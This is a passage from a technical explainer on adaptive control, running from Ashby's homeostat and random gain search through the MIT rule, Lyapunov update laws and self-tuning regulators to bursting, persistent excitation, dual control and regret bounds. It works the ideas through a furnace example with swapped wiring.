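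Independence protects what one part has learned, but it also prevents other parts from using it and rules out any task that needs several parts to work together. Ashby therefore wanted connections that come and go. A learner driver swerves towards the pavement when changing gear, while an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering and still coordinate the two when taking a corner. Ashby proposed that many variables stay constant for much of the time, and that a constant variable passes on no disturbance, so the parts on either side of it are temporarily separate.

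In his working notes, summarised on ashby.info, Ashby estimated that keeping r reactions separate by spreading them out would take about r² places, which he considered too wasteful. His estimate fits a simple probability calculation. If ten reactions land at random among 100 places, the chance that no two share a place is 63%, and this chance falls quickly as the number of places decreases.

The homeostat lacks even the anemone's memory. When it adapts to a second environment, it loses its solution to the first and has to search again if the first returns. Ashby contrasted this with living things, and one of his own examples, the single-celled pond animal *Stentor*, shows the difference. When a cloud of irritating particles reaches it, the trumpet-shaped *Stentor* first bends aside, then reverses the current of water at its mouth, and finally contracts into its tube. If the particles are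 still there when it comes out, it skips the earlier reactions and contracts at once.

Ashby gave no measurements of how the homeostat's search time grows with its size. Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, measured this by simulating the homeostat on an IBM 1410 computer. Whenever a variable passed its limit, the program chose new random whole numbers from −9 to 9 as the strengths of the connections into that unit. Capehart used the program to search for settings that remained stable when one unit's feedback onto itself changed sign, and to repeat Ashby's training experiment.

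| Task | Variables | Runs that adapted | Average changes of setting in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reversal | 2 | 9 of 10 | 1.2 |
| Repeated reversal | 4 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 |
| Repeated reversal | 7 | 2 of 5 | about 20 |
| Training | 4 | 6 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Training | 7 | 2 of 5 | 7.5 |
| Training | 10 | 0 of 9 | none adapted |

The averages leave out the runs that never adapted, so they understate the growth. There are also too few runs to tell whether the growth is exponential, though Capehart described it that way. The nine failed runs with ten variables took 17 hours of computer time.

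In the runs with four or more variables, Capehart had made the problem easier by making every unit's feedback onto itself negative, so that each unit alone would settle. When the program also drew those signs at random, only one of nine four-variable runs succeeded on the reversal task and none of nine on the training task. For two variables, Ashby had worked out that making both self-connections negative raises the chance of stability from 1/4 to 3/4. But he also showed that stable parts can form an unstable whole, with an example of three linked variables in which each variable and each pair is stable alone but all three together are unstable. *Neural Control of Redundant (Abundant) Systems as Algorithms Stabilizing Subspaces* (2015) also finds that randomly chosen feedback has very little chance of stabilising a system with many variables. It proposes acting first on whichever variable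 is moving fastest, which raises the chance considerably.

Larger networks do not always do so badly. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, simulated a thousand networks of each type, in which every unit had to keep its output between 0.4 and 0.6. In one version, a unit outside this range redrew the curve that turned its input into its output. Nearly all the networks settled within about 30 steps, although larger ones took longer. One likely reason is that a unit redraws only its own curve, and only when its output is out of range, so units that have settled mostly stay settled.

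In the other version, the units kept their curves and randomly chose new strengths for their incoming connections. Some of these networks never settled. One unit's curve had no point between 0.4 and 0.6, so no input could produce an acceptable output, and the unit kept changing its connection strengths forever. Williams's networks also had trouble passing signals on. They could learn to give a high output for one input and a low output for another if every unit received the input directly. This was extremely difficult when the output unit had to get the signal from its neighbours, because they had adapted to keep their outputs steady.

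### Robots with limits

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby suggested that a moving homeostat could seek out bright places. Battle (2014), in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, tried this in simulation and found that adding units lengthened the time to reach equilibrium, while removing connections between units shortened it. Battle then built a physical robot, described in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It had four light sensors and two motors. Each motor had its own homeostat unit, and the two units were not directly connected. Every three seconds the program checked whether the light had become too dim or a motor had reached its limit, and if so it drew new connection strengths. Settings that survived 20 checks, or one minute, counted as stable.

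The robot found settings that drove it backwards in a circle around the lamp, once every 6.7 seconds. It also found many that made it spin on the spot, which Battle calls degenerate. Spinning satisfies the limits because the light stays constant if the robot goes nowhere. Separate routines helped the search by backing the robot away from the lamp after a collision and bringing it back when it strayed too far. Battle doesn't report how many settings failed, so the experiment shows that the method can work on a real robot but gives little indication of how many settings it has to try.

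In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* described simulated robots that steered towards lights with a small neural network. When a neuron's activity went out of bounds, its connections began to change by a local rule instead of jumping to random values. Artificial evolution had selected robots that both reached the lights and kept their neurons within bounds. Di Paolo then swapped left and right in their vision, which they had not evolved to handle. The robots could no longer approach lights, and in most of them neurons also went out of bounds, so their connections started to change. After long periods of failure, the robots approached lights again.

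Keeping neurons within bounds does not obviously lead a robot to a lamp. The robot's adaptation seems to depend mostly on the evolved link between the two, and where the inversion left the neurons within bounds, nothing would have triggered a change. Di Paolo writes in the abstract that the model leaves a series of questions unsolved. Williams describes a later Di Paolo robot that is closer to the homeostat. In this robot, a falling battery charge triggers changes in the links from sensors to motors. It adapted even when its vision switched back and forth, but there was no guarantee of how long this would take.

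### Searches that must succeed

In the 1980s, control theorists replaced the random draw with a planned order and proved that some searches of this kind always succeed. The furnace shows how such a proof can work. Its controller now has a list of two gains, 0.5 and −0.5. It keeps its present gain as long as every step shrinks the error by at least 10%, and otherwise moves to the next gain on the list. With the wires swapped, the error rises from 10 to 17, and the controller switches to −0.5. The error then falls to 11.9, 8.3 and 5.8, whereas it reached 49 in the earlier version with the rising limit.

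Suppose that at least one gain on the list shrinks the error by 10% per step. Once the controller reaches such a gain, it never leaves it, so it always makes fewer changes than there are gains on the list. The controller changes its gain in response to the trend of the error instead of its size, so it can distinguish a large error that is shrinking from one that is growing.

Minyue Fu and Ross Barmish proved a far more general result in 1986. Their plants are linear but can have many state variables that the controller does not measure. The error may therefore rise for a while even under a good controller, and the test has to allow for this. The designer must know an upper bound on the number of state variables and a bounded range that contains the plant's unknown constants. A finite list of controllers then covers every possible plant, the switching stops after finitely many changes, and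 the error decays exponentially.

Bengt Mårtensson had shown in 1985 that even the bounded range is unnecessary. The designer only needs to know how many state variables some successful controller would have. The controller's settings move along a path that passes arbitrarily close to every possible setting, and a running total of the squared inputs and outputs determines how far along the path they are. While the loop is unstable, the total grows and the search continues. The settings move more slowly as the total rises, so they eventually stay near a good value long enough for the error to die away. The total then levels off, and the search stops.

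Neither theorem ensures that the system performs well during the search. Mårtensson's theorem sets no useful limit on how large the error can become before the search ends. In the basic form of the method, a small steady disturbance can also keep the total growing forever. Both theorems assume that the plant is linear and does not change.

These searches also use very little of the information in each failure. When the furnace's error goes from 10 to 17 under a gain of 0.5, a random search uses only the fact that 0.5 was a bad choice. But if the factor of 1.2 is known, the plant's equation gives 17 = 12 − 5b, so this single step is enough to show that b is −1.

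## Gradual adjustment from measured error

An adaptive controller uses the size and direction of its error to work out how to change its settings, rather than trying settings at random. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes direct from indirect schemes. A direct scheme adjusts the controller's gains to reduce the difference between the plant's behaviour and the behaviour the designer wants. An indirect scheme estimates the plant's unknown constants and calculates the gains from those estimates, much as the furnace's equation gave b = −1 after a single step.

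### The MIT rule

The prototype of the direct schemes came from Whitaker and colleagues at MIT in 1958. Their system contained a reference model, a unit that received the same commands as the aircraft's control system and produced the response the designers wanted. According to Åström, this was the system the F-101A carried in the 1961 test flights.

Let e be the plant's output minus the model's output. The quantity to reduce is e²/2, which is zero only when the plant follows the model exactly. If the controller raises a setting θ slightly, e changes at the rate ∂e/∂θ, so e²/2 changes at the rate e·∂e/∂θ. Moving θ against this slope gives the MIT rule:

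dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

Here dθ/dt is the speed at which the setting changes, and γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer chooses to make adaptation faster or slower.

For the furnace, suppose the reference model halves the error at every step. With gain k, the furnace's next error is (1.2 − bk)·x(t), which differs from the model's by e = (0.7 − bk)·x(t). The slope ∂e/∂k is therefore −b·x(t), and the rule, written in steps, is

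k(t+1) = k(t) + γ·b·x(t)·e

The formula contains b, whose value is unavailable to the controller. Designers usually merge the magnitude of b into γ, but they still have to supply the sign of b.

This rule can handle the worn heater, with b = 0.2. If the error starts at 1 degree, the gain starts at 0.5 and the designer sets the product γb to 1, the error rises to 1.1 and then falls, reaching 0.18 by step 8. The gain climbs to 1.1, 1.7 and 2.1 and levels off near 2.58. It stops short of 3.5, the gain that would match the reference model, because each change in k is proportional to the square of the furnace's error and so shrinks as the error does. The loop eventually removes about 32% of the error per step instead of half.

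With the swapped wires, b is −1, and the same rule makes things worse if the designer has assumed that b is positive. The first adjustment raises the gain from 0.5 to 1.7, which raises the loop's multiplier from 1.7 to 2.9. Even with the right sign, the MIT rule can make a loop unstable, so control theorists looked for adjustment rules with a proof of stability.

### A total error that cannot grow

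Annaswamy and Fradkov credit several researchers of the 1960s, including Shackcloth and Butchart in 1965 and Parks in 1966, with basing adaptation on a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer defines one number, V, that measures all the errors in the system, and then chooses the update rule so that V can never increase.

Åström and Bernhardsson work this out in their lectures for a plant with one state variable. Let y be a furnace's temperature above its surroundings and u the heater's power. The furnace, the reference model and the controller are

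dy/dt = −a·y + b·u

dyₘ/dt = −aₘ·yₘ + bₘ·r

u = θ₁·r − θ₂·y

where r is the commanded temperature and yₘ is the model's output. The designer chooses aₘ and bₘ, with aₘ positive, but does not know a or b. If they were known, the gains θ₁ = bₘ/b and θ₂ = (aₘ − a)/b would make the furnace behave exactly like the model.

Two quantities measure how far the gains are from these values:

p = b·θ₁ − bₘ

q = b·θ₂ + a − aₘ

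Both are zero when the gains are right. Subtracting the model's equation from the furnace's gives the behaviour of the error e = y − yₘ:

de/dt = −aₘ·e + p·r − q·y

The measure of total error adds the squares of all three quantities:

V = ½·[e² + (p² + q²)/(bγ)]

Its rate of change works out as

dV/dt = −aₘ·e² + p·(r·e + (1/γ)·dθ₁/dt) + q·(−y·e + (1/γ)·dθ₂/dt)

The designer cannot calculate p or q, because they contain a and b. But the update rule is the designer's to choose, and this choice makes both brackets zero:

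dθ₁/dt = −γ·r·e

dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e

This leaves dV/dt = −aₘ·e², which is never positive. The update rule uses only r, y and e, all of which the controller can measure. The MIT rule for the same furnace is almost identical, except that it smooths r and y with a filter before multiplying them by e.

In Åström and Bernhardsson's example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and aₘ = bₘ = 2, so the right gains are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. If both gains and e start at zero and γ = 1, then V starts at 5. Since e²/2 is part of V, the error can never exceed √10, about 3.2, whatever commands the furnace receives.

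The proof also has to show that the error dies away. V loses aₘ·e² per unit of time and cannot fall below zero, so the total of e² over all time is finite. A finite total doesn't prove that e goes to zero. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a curve with an endless series of spikes, all of height one but each narrower than the last. The area under it is finite, about 2.72, yet the curve never settles to zero. A result called Barbalat's lemma rules out such spikes if there is a limit to how steep the curve can get. The steepness of e² is limited here because e, y and the gains all stay bounded as long as the commands do.

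The argument does not show that p and q go to zero. The furnace can follow its model perfectly with the wrong gains, for example when a constant command produces data that cannot distinguish θ₁ from θ₂. Researchers are still working on rules that also find the right gains, and *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) tests one on a simulated aircraft.

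The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the sign of b. With a negative b, V could fall without limit while the errors grew. If b is known to be negative, reversing the signs in the update rule repairs the proof, but a controller that might meet either wiring has no such option. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Nussbaum (1983) with a way of doing without the sign, and warn that some extensions of this kind are less robust.
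- Some setting of the gains makes the loop match the reference model.
- The constants a and b do not change.
- No disturbance or measurement noise enters the loop.
- The plant has the form that the equations give it. For larger plants, the classical proofs require the designer to know how many state variables the plant has and how directly the input affects the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no real plant meets this condition, because every one has small delays and fast behaviour that its model leaves out.
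- If the controller measures only the output of a larger plant, the plant must also have what engineers call stable zeros. This means that the input needed to hold the output on target does not itself grow without limit.

### Estimating the plant and trusting the estimate

Rudolf Kalman proposed an indirect scheme in 1958. At every sampling instant, the controller would estimate the constants in a model of the plant and then calculate the best control law for that model. General-purpose computers were too bulky and expensive, so Kalman had a special one built, but Åström reports that the regulator never worked. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analyses a simpler version that worked. This version estimates the constants by least squares and uses a control law that minimises the variance of the output.

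Least squares chooses the estimate that makes the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The recursive form updates the old estimate with each new measurement, so the controller does not have to store past data. For the furnace x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t), with 1.2 known and b unknown, the steps are:

1. Predict the next error as 1.2x(t) + b̂·u(t), where b̂ is the current estimate of b.
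2. Measure x(t+1) and subtract the prediction from it.
3. Multiply this difference by K = P·u(t)/(1 + P·u(t)²) and add the result to b̂.
4. Replace P by P/(1 + P·u(t)²).

P measures how uncertain the estimate is. It shrinks as evidence accumulates, so later measurements move the estimate less. If the plant may change, the designer can add a forgetting factor that discounts old data. With a factor of 0.95 per step, a measurement from 20 steps ago has about 36% of its original weight.

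The control law is u = −1.2x/b̂, which would bring the error to zero in one step if b̂ were correct. Suppose the error is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, but b is really −1 because the wires are swapped. The first action is −1.2/0.5 = −2.4, which raises the error to 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. The heater contributed 2.4 degrees in response to an action of −2.4, so the new estimate is −1 if the initial guess had no weight. The next action is 1.2 × 3.6 = 4.32, and the error becomes 4.32 − 4.32 = 0.

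If the initial guess has some weight, with P starting at 1, the estimate goes to −0.78 and then −0.96. The error goes from 1 to 3.6, −1.2 and then 0.06, so the controller needs one more step to bring it close to zero.

Acting on an estimate as if it were true is called certainty equivalence. It is convenient but has no general guarantee, and Landau and colleagues note that each scheme of this kind needs its own analysis. The first action in the example shows one of the risks, because the controller had little evidence about b but acted as forcefully as if it had measured b to be 0.5. An estimate of 0.01 would have produced an action of −120.

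A cautious controller takes the uncertainty into account. If b has an expected value of b̂ and a variance of P, the action that minimises the expected square of the next error is

u = −1.2·b̂·x/(b̂² + P)

With b̂ = 0.5 and P = 1, this gives −0.48 instead of −2.4, and the error rises only to 1.68. But smaller actions reveal less about b when measurements are noisy. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which the controller balances an action's immediate effect on performance against the information it would provide about the system. Åström describes the idea as very interesting but unfortunately very complicated to compute.

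### A false estimate that gives the right control

A self-tuning regulator can sometimes find the best control law even though its estimate is wrong. Åström and Bernhardsson give the example of a plant that follows

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 3u(t) + w(t+1) − 0.3w(t)

where w(t) is a random shock at step t. Part of each shock comes back with the opposite sign one step later. The best law is u = −0.2y, which leaves only the newest shock, and no controller can predict that.

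Now suppose the regulator uses the simpler model y(t+1) = α·y(t) + u(t) + w(t+1) and estimates only α. This model has the wrong strength for the action, 1 instead of 3, and leaves out the returning part of the shocks. The regulator applies u = −α̂·y, where α̂ is its estimate, so the model predicts that the next output will be zero apart from the shock, and the prediction error is the next output itself. Least squares settles only when the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the data used to make the predictions, which here means that each output must be uncorrelated with the one before. In a stable loop, this happens only when α̂ is 0.2. This value differs from the true coefficient, 0.9, but equals the gain in the best law.

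Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, simulated a plant of this form, and after 50 steps the gain performed almost as well as the best possible one. The 1973 theorems assume that the estimates converge. In 1980, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved that the inputs and outputs stay bounded and that the regulator converges to the best law. Their theorem requires that the plant have stable zeros and that the designer know its delay, upper limits on its complexity and the sign of its leading gain.

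### What the model adds to the search

In the furnace example, the self-tuning regulator identifies the swapped wires after one bad action. The error peaks at 3.6 times its starting value, compared with roughly 3,600 times in a typical random search. The gap widens with more unknowns. In a linear model without noise, ten sufficiently different measurements are enough to determine ten constants, while a random search for ten gains at once takes about a million rounds.

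Both methods require a workable setting that the controller can reach. Landau and colleagues call this the fundamental hypothesis of adaptive control. For every plant the controller might meet, there must be parameter values that let a controller of the same fixed structure do the job. Unlike random search, the self-tuning regulator also needs a broadly correct equation relating its actions to their results.

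A steady draught that cools the furnace by 3 degrees per step disrupts the regulator if its model has no term for draughts. The table compares the two cases, with b = −1 and no weight on the initial guess.

| Step | Error, no draught | Estimate of b | Error, with draught | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 3.4 | −0.29 |
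| 4 | 0 | −1 | −13.0 | −1.04 |

The regulator's first action should cool the furnace but heats it by 2.4 degrees. The draught cools it by more than that, so the temperature still falls. The regulator treats the whole change as the effect of its own action, so it estimates that the wiring is correct and the heater is weak. It then acts more and more strongly until the error reaches −13. A random search would not make this mistake, because it doesn't infer a cause from the error. Adding the draught to the model as a second unknown would fix the problem, though the regulator would then need more varied data.

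The model is wrong in both the noise example and the draught example, but the results are opposite, so a designer needs to know which errors a given scheme can tolerate. In Åström's experience by 1975, engineers new to self-tuning regulators could learn to use them after a short training period. They still had to choose the number of constants in the model, the initial estimates, the rate of forgetting and the time between samples. The most common mistake was to add self-tuning to a control design that would not have worked even with the right constants.

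Neither the MIT rule nor the self-tuning regulator tests a new gain against the old one before keeping it. According to Landau and colleagues, designers often add a supervisory level that checks whether conditions are suitable for adaptation.

### From ore crushers to drones

By 1975, self-tuning regulators were running paper machines and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of FORTRAN. A computer in Lund, Sweden, used a home-made modem to control the ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna. Åström reports that production rose by 15%, and that adaptive steering cut ships' fuel consumption by 3%. The Swedish company ASEA, now part of ABB, turned the method into a commercial product in the early 1980s.

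Annaswamy and Fradkov list cement mills, chemical reactors, glass furnaces and the JDAM guided bomb among the applications of adaptive control. They say that industry has adopted it more slowly than model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. They suggest this may be because adaptive methods are complex and need to be tuned in real time.

Small flying robots face changes in load and airflow that are hard to model, and many researchers use L1 adaptive control, the method that Hovakimyan and colleagues describe. An L1 controller runs a model of the vehicle alongside the real one and attributes any difference in their motion to an unknown force. It filters rapid variations out of its estimate of that force, then cancels what remains. *L1-MPPI* (2026) combines this with a planner that simulates many possible manoeuvres, and reports real drone flights at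 up to 13.5 metres per second with accelerations of up to 2.5 g. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for drones that handle objects, includes both an L1 controller and a PID controller. The L1 version switches off the PID's accumulated-error terms and uses the adaptive force estimates instead.

Model-reference control is also still in use. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) reports hovering experiments in which an adaptive controller held the robot's position with significantly less error than a benchmark controller did.

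Landau and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement for commercial jets, called gain scheduling, in which the autopilot looks up its gains in a table by speed and altitude. The gains change in flight, but the system does not measure whether a change has helped. Hovakimyan and colleagues explain that certification relies on safety margins that engineers compute in advance for every operating point, which are much harder to compute for a controller that chooses its own gains.

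## Learning from data the controller itself produced

A self-tuning regulator estimates a model of the plant from a record of its own actions and their results. Its current rule determines those actions, so the rule limits what the regulator can learn from the record. For example, a furnace controller has to keep the furnace on target while it runs its tests, so it can't freely choose which temperatures to test, as a chemist studying a reaction can.

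### Two furnaces with the same record

Suppose the furnace follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and the controller has to estimate both a and b. It applies u = −0.5x, and the error x shrinks by 30% at every step. A furnace with a = 1.2 and b = 1 behaves this way, because 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. A furnace with a = 0.2 and b = −1 does too, because 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The second furnace would settle quickly if left alone, but its wires are swapped, so the controller slows it down.

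| Gain k in u = −k·x | Multiplier if a = 1.2, b = 1 | Multiplier if a = 0.2, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

A gain of 1.2 is ideal for one furnace but makes the other unstable, and a gain of −0.2 does the reverse. While the controller keeps its gain at 0.5, no amount of data can distinguish the two. In Åström's general form of the problem, where u = −k·x, adding any number α to b and αk to a leaves the record unchanged. For these furnaces, k is 0.5 and α is −2. Random disturbances don't help, because u is still exactly −0.5 times x however much x varies.

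A small departure from the rule is enough to tell the two furnaces apart. If the error is 10 and the controller uses a gain of 0.6 for one step, the next error is 6 in one furnace and 8 in the other. Adding 1 to the usual action works equally well, giving 8 or 6. An adaptive controller changes its gain while it learns, so it gets some of this information without departing from its rule on purpose. But as its estimates settle, its gain does too, and it stops getting this information.

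The estimate can even describe the controller instead of the plant. Suppose disturbances cause nearly all the movement in x. The most regular pattern in the record is then the controller's rule, u = −0.5x, and fitting x as a multiple of u gives −2, the negative inverse of the controller's gain. Åström warns that identification from closed-loop data gives this result when no outside command is moving the loop.

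### When the ambiguity does no harm

A gain of 1.2 removes the error in one step for the furnace with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and for every other furnace in which a is 1.2 times b, such as one with a = 2.4 and b = 2. The controller cannot tell these furnaces apart, but 1.2 is the best gain for all of them. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) uses a one-variable plant of this kind to show that a controller can find the best rule without identifying the plant.

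This depends on the goal. Suppose fuel also matters, and the controller should minimise the average of x² + u² while random shocks disturb the furnace. If its model has a = 1.2 and b = 1, it will use a gain of about 0.79 and predict that each error will be 0.41 times the last, apart from the shocks. A furnace with a = 1.99 and b = 2 will match this prediction almost exactly. The best gain for that furnace is 0.88, but no prediction error will lead the controller to it, so the average of x² + u² will stay about 4% higher than necessary.

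In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) states the general condition for avoiding this trap. Some changes in the plant do not show up in the data that the best controller generates. Controller identifiability holds if, at least to a first approximation, none of these changes would alter the best gain.

### Bursting

An adaptive loop can run smoothly for a long time, break into violent oscillation and then calm down again without any change in the plant. Engineers call this bursting. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, counts it among the failures that had to be explained before people could have confidence in adaptive control.

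Anderson's explanation needs only a plant with two unknown constants. Let y be the furnace's temperature above its surroundings, r the target and u the heater's power:

dy/dt = −c·y + b·u

The designer wants the gap between y and r to close at a rate d. With estimates b̂ and ĉ, the controller applies

u = [(ĉ − d)·y + d·r]/b̂

When the temperature and the power are both constant, dy/dt is zero and y/u = b/c. The data then determine this ratio but neither constant separately. If the estimates have the right ratio, the terms in c cancel and the closed loop becomes

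dy/dt = −(bd/b̂)·(y − r)

The factor −bd/b̂ is the loop's pole. Deviations from the target die away if it is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive. At y = r nothing moves in either case, so the furnace can sit exactly on target while its controller becomes dangerous. A burst then develops as follows:

1. The signals are constant, and the estimates have the right ratio.
2. Noise and small errors push b̂ and ĉ up or down together. The ratio stays right, so no prediction error arises to push them back.
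3. Eventually b̂ gets the wrong sign, and the pole turns positive. (The loop may misbehave before that, since the controller divides by b̂ and acts violently when b̂ is close to zero.)
4. A tiny deviation begins to grow. If d is 1 per minute and b̂ has drifted to −b/2, a deviation of 0.01 degrees would reach 10 degrees in about three and a half minutes.
5. The temperature and power now vary enough to separate b from c, and the estimates return to roughly the right values.
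6. The loop settles, the signals become constant again, and the drift resumes.

The instability therefore also corrects the estimates. Slower adaptation would probably lengthen the quiet periods, but it would not remove the cause. A forgetting factor makes the problem worse, because the estimator discards old evidence without gaining new evidence to replace it. With a factor of 0.95, the uncertainty P about an untested combination of constants grows 169-fold in 100 steps, and a little noise can then move the estimates a long way. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* constructs a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods and derives a lower limit on how badly they perform in the worst case when the signals are too uniform.

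Anderson gives a related warning that an identified model may be valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that the adaptive algorithm recommends can introduce instability. The pair a = 0.2, b = −1 predicts the original furnace's behavior perfectly under a gain of 0.5 but is useless for predicting it under a gain of −0.2.

### How varied the signals must be

The remedy for drifting estimates is persistent excitation, which means enough variation in the loop's signals to tell its unknown constants apart. For the furnace with unknown a and b, the condition requires a window length N and a positive number α such that

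Σ (p·x(s) + q·u(s))² ≥ α

for every window of N consecutive steps s and every p and q with p² + q² = 1. In words, no fixed combination of the signals may stay close to zero throughout any window. The rule u = −0.5x fails because 0.5x + u is always zero. With more unknowns, φ(s) stands for the list of signals that multiply them, and the condition becomes Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ≥ αI, where I is the identity matrix. The word "persistent" matters because one burst of variation at the start would not stop the estimates from drifting later.

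Åström counts how many constants an input signal on its own can separate. An input that never changes can separate only one, because each value repeats the one before. A sinusoid can separate two. For example, a sinusoid sampled four times per cycle runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. No fixed equation links two neighbouring values, but each value is always the negative of the one two steps earlier, so a third delayed copy of the signal adds nothing new. Each further frequency adds two more constants. A linear plant with ten unknown constants therefore needs at least five sinusoids, while white noise can separate any number.

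Because x and u arise inside the loop, the designer can't choose them directly, but can choose the command or add an extra signal to the controller's action. Either one moves the furnace away from where it should be. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control, because control requires small signals but estimation requires large ones.

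### Actions that control and probe

In Feldbaum's dual control, the controller considers both effects of an action before choosing it. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a very simple version of this problem in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. Their plant has no memory and a single unknown constant θ (here a property of the plant). Its output is y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. As in the furnace's least-squares estimate, an action u changes the uncertainty P to P/(1 + P·u²). An action of zero therefore leaves P unchanged. Starting from P = 1, an action of 1 halves P, and an action of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

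To find the best action, the controller has to put a price on that reduction, and the price depends on everything it will do later. For the furnace with a = 1.2 and b unknown, let V be the smallest total cost that the controller can expect from step t onwards:

V(t; x, b̂, P) = min over u of E[x(t+1)² + V(t+1; x(t+1), b̂(t+1), P(t+1))]

E means the expected value. One solves this equation backwards from the last step, where only the immediate cost matters and the best action is the cautious one, u = −1.2·b̂·x/(b̂² + P). One step earlier, the controller must average the resulting cost over every measurement it might get, and each measurement would give a different b̂. That average has no simple formula. Wang and colleagues note that even their plant without memory generally has no closed-form solution. They identify exceptions in which the expected future cost does not depend on the current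 action, so treating the estimate as true is still the best choice for that step.

Numerical solutions quickly become impractical as the number of unknown parameters grows. Åström describes one for a plant with only b unknown. Rescaling reduces x, b̂ and P to two numbers, which a grid of 128 by 128 points covers. If a is also unknown, the controller has to keep track of six numbers: the error, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. Without a similar rescaling, a grid with 128 points for each number would have about 4.4 trillion points.

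Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action into three terms. The first is what the cost would be without uncertainty. The second, caution, rises with the size of the action, because a large input through a poorly known gain has a poorly known effect. The third, probing, falls as the action gets larger, because a large input makes later estimates more accurate. To test how much probing is worth, they compared controllers on an example small enough to solve by simulation. In it, a constant push drives the plant away from zero, and the controller has two actions to counteract it. They averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each controller. The push was 3.5 per step in four of their seven cases and 1 in the other three.

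In one case the initial estimate of b was zero, so b was as likely to be negative as positive. Four of the controllers, including two designed to learn, applied no input at the first step. They therefore learned nothing about b and applied no input at the second step either, and their average loss was 24.10. A controller that included the probing term applied a first input of 2.40 and reduced the average loss to 18.70. The best possible first input, 1.67, gave 17.60.

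Probing helps much less in the other six cases. The initial estimate of b was not zero, so ordinary control actions also produced information, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call accidental learning. In one of these cases, acting as if the estimate were true gave a first action of 5.30 and a cost of 17.18, compared with 2.46 and 12.50 for the optimum. Most of the improvement came from caution. In the last case, the controller with the probing term did slightly worse than all the other controllers. Two steps leave little time to use what a probe reveals, so these results probably understate the value of probing in a longer task.

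### Caution that switches off learning

A controller that is only cautious can get stuck taking small actions that teach it little about b. If the furnace controller has b̂ = 0.1 and P = 1, the cautious action is only −0.12x. With a measurement noise variance of 1, one measurement halves P only if the action has a size of at least 1, which requires an error of more than 8 degrees. If b can also change over time, P rises when measurements provide little information. At P = 4 the action shrinks to −0.03x, which produces even less information, so P rises further.

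Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The furnace's controller would eventually start acting again, because the error grows by itself until even a cautious action is large enough to be informative. In a plant that is stable without control, the error does not keep growing, so the controller can stay off for a long time. Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control only for plants whose constants hardly change.

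Practical dual controllers patch the cautious one. According to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, many of them add a term to the cost that measures the quality of the estimates. Others set a minimum size for the action, put a ceiling on the uncertainty or inject a probing signal. In one version that Ritschel presents, a single number ρ sets the attitude to uncertainty. For the furnace it gives

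u = −1.2·b̂·x/(b̂² − ρP)

With b̂ = 0.5, P = 1 and x = 1, setting ρ = −1 gives the earlier cautious action, −0.48, and ρ = 0 gives −2.4, the earlier action that treats the estimate as true. At ρ = 0.1 the action is −4, which is stronger than control alone would justify and so more informative. The formula breaks down when ρP reaches b̂², so it needs care when the uncertainty is large.

### What learning costs in the long run

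Recent theory measures a learning controller by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates over T steps compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. For a rough estimate, assume the controller adds random probing of variance s to every action, which adds about sT to the regret. The squared error of its estimates falls to about 1/(sT), and a gain based on those estimates adds a similar amount at every step, or about 1/s in total. The sum sT + 1/s is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. In practice the controller can probe strongly at first and then gradually reduce the probing.

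According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), in 2018 Dean and colleagues derived the first regret bound for controllers that treat their estimates as true. Over T steps, the bound grew as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Mania, Tu and Recht lowered this to √T in 2019, which for a million steps is 1,000 instead of 10,000. In 2020, Simchowitz and Foster proved that no method can improve on √T growth in the worst case when the plant is fully unknown. A sum of sinusoids works as well as a random probing signal and is more robust to dynamics that the model leaves out.

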